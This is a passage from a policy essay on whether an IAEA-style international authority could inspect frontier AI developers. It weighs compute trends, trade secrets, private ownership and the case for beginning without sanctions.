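What inspectors would have to look for also changes quickly. The IAEA has treated 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb since the 1970s. The computing cost of training a model of a given ability, by contrast, falls about tenfold every two years, according to Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a run that costs €1 billion today would cost €10 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford it. Belfield concedes that the case for his agency would be much weaker if better methods, or training spread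 over many sites, made large data centres less important.

A model also changes while the developer trains it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Inspectors would therefore have to be present throughout training, whereas inspectors at a uranium store can return every few months to check the seals.

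Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI than to inspecting nuclear plants. Nuclear inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves an enrichment plant without learning how its centrifuges work. To judge an AI model, evaluators often need to know how the company trained it, which is what its competitors most want to know. Anthropic generally withholds its models' design even from the evaluator METR, partly because METR's staff may also work for other companies.

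When the IAEA began work in 1957, governments owned or tightly controlled most of the relevant nuclear facilities, so a government that accepted inspections could usually ensure that inspectors got access. The leading American AI models, however, are controlled by private companies, which may know more about them than the US government does. States could let a supranational authority deal with the companies directly, but only the EU's member states have done so for AI.

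### Whether to begin without sanctions

The best argument for starting without penalties is that inspectors get in sooner. METR began work inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay, while the Commission had to wait two years after the AI Act was adopted before it could demand access. Governments may also find it easier to join a body that can't punish their companies. But companies that invite inspectors choose the terms, and OpenAI's are narrow. The developer with the most to hide is also likely to be the last to let inspectors in.

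Another argument for non-punitive enforcement is that nobody yet knows how to inspect a frontier developer well, and early visits would show which records matter and which tests work. This is a good reason not to fine developers for choosing the wrong test, but a weak reason to tolerate them refusing entry or giving false answers, since inspectors can recognise both without settled science.

Supporters also hope that engineers will talk more openly to someone who can't fine their employer. OpenAI's list of approved employees suggests that this effect is limited. A company that faces lawsuits at home has reason to be careful about what its staff say, regardless of the authority's powers.

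Opponents expect the duties to stay light. Company E would accept a delay of 12 days, so an authority that wanted perfect compliance would learn to ask for no more. Belfield replies that institutions grow, and that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But those safeguards expanded much more slowly than AI changes. The IAEA adopted its model agreement for much wider inspections in 1997, forty years after its foundation and six years after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

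A weak authority could also delay a stronger one, because politicians can point to it when asked for a law. Its founders could reduce this risk by setting a date for penalties to begin, as the EU did. Some companies will wait until then to comply, as several apparently did with their training data summaries. However, the states would have to agree on the penalties at the outset, which removes much of the advantage of starting without them.

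The authority may also shield violators from criticism. A developer can advertise that international inspectors work in its offices, and few readers will ask what the inspectors are allowed to examine. Critics may then look elsewhere, as they possibly did with members of Responsible Care. Apollo Research insisted on the right to describe publicly what it could not examine. That helps regulators and journalists who read the whole report, but Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

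One compromise would treat failed tests and refused inspections differently. For the first few years, a developer whose safeguards fell short would face only corrective orders and publicity, so that inspectors could learn and engineers could admit mistakes. But the member states would agree in advance to restrict chips or cloud capacity for any developer that shut inspectors out or lied to them. Honest developers would have little to fear from this rule, so they should accept it more readily than fines for unsafe models. The compromise wouldn't solve the problem of Company E, which let inspectors in and told them the truth but still refused to change.
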